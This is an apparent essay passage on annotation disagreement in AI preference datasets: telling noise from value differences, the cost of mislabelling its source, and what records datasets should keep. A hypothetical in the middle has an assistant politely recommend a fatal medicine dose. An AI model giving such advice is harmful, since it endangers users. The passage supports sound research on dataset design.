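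*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement caused by unclear guidelines or errors as noise to fix, and disagreement caused by personal beliefs and experiences as signal to keep. This division is sensible, but applying it requires finding out what caused each disagreement.

The standard need not follow the majority. Zhang and colleagues mention developers who have an assistant refuse a request if any users think it should. Such a policy can be consistent and still take a minority's objection seriously.

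The two positions are also partly compatible, because a platform can enforce one standard and still record who objects to it. Raters could say whether a comment breaks the rule and, separately, whether they would remove it themselves. The platform would act on the first answer and use the second to count how many raters disagree with the rule. Asking both questions takes more of the raters' time, so the platform might ask the second only for a sample.

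### Which error costs more

Mislabelling the source of a disagreement leads to the wrong remedy. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training when raters misunderstand the task, clearer wording when the policy is ambiguous, and deliberation when people hold different values. A developer who mistakes a difference in how raters read the task for a difference in values might convene a panel from two towns, Ashby and Milford, to negotiate over a reply they already agree on. The study that led to the panel could also give people a false belief about one of the towns.

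Mislabelling can do more damage if the developer trains a model on the ratings. Suppose an assistant politely recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, and ten raters judge whether the reply is harmful. All ten know the dose could kill, but four read "harmful" as "offensive" and tick "no". A developer who treats the split as a difference of perspective will wrongly teach the model that 40% of people see no danger in the reply.

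Mistaking a difference in values for unclear wording is harder to notice, because the new rule raises agreement and the project seems to have improved. It is also harder to undo. Another team can test a false claim about Ashby and Milford by asking people the narrower questions. But if raters recorded only what the rule required, no later analysis can recover their own views. The team would have to ask them again, perhaps years later, when their views may have changed.

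Removing real disagreement is usually the worse mistake in a study of public values, but preserving a misreading may be worse in a narrow safety check, such as whether a dose is dangerous. A designer who doesn't yet know the source of the disagreement can limit both risks by keeping the original labels and asking some of the raters what they meant before writing a new rule.

### What a dataset should document

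People who reuse a dataset can rarely question its raters, so they depend on what the original team recorded. Plank recommends releasing each rater's labels, describing how the team collected them, and including as much background information as possible, such as rater codes and the time each label took. She also mentions projects that collected notes of uncertainty or short written reasons. To tell whether raters read the question differently or hold different values, a team also needs to keep records about the question itself.

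| What the team records | What later users can check |
|---|---|
| The exact question and every version of the guidelines, with the version behind each label | Whether ratings changed when the wording did |
| Whether raters had to apply a standard or give their own view | Whether a label is evidence of the rater's opinion |
| Each rater's labels, under a code that stays the same throughout | Whether the same people take the same side on similar items |
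| For a sample of items, each rater's restatement of the question and reason for the label | Whether raters answered the same question |
| For the same sample, answers to narrower questions and an overall judgement that avoids the disputed word | Whether a gap between raters or groups remains |
| Labels from before any discussion, and raters' objections to new rules | Whether a rule corrected a misunderstanding or overruled a value |
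| The items and raters the team removed, with its reasons | Whether agreement is high because dissenters or difficult items are missing |

Many published datasets lack even basic records. Jiang and de Marneffe note that teams often do not release annotators' identities, so nobody can tell whether the same people keep disagreeing. Zhang and colleagues studied two collections that had originally appeared with only combined labels, one of them without its most disputed items. They released the individual ratings, so other researchers can now study the disagreements too.

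Detailed records can put raters' privacy at risk, because a rater's age, town and occupation may be enough to identify them, especially alongside their opinions on religion or politics. The team can replace names with codes, publish broad age bands, and give the written reasons only to researchers who agree to protect them. The question's wording and the guidelines' history contain no information about the raters, so the team can nearly always publish those in full.
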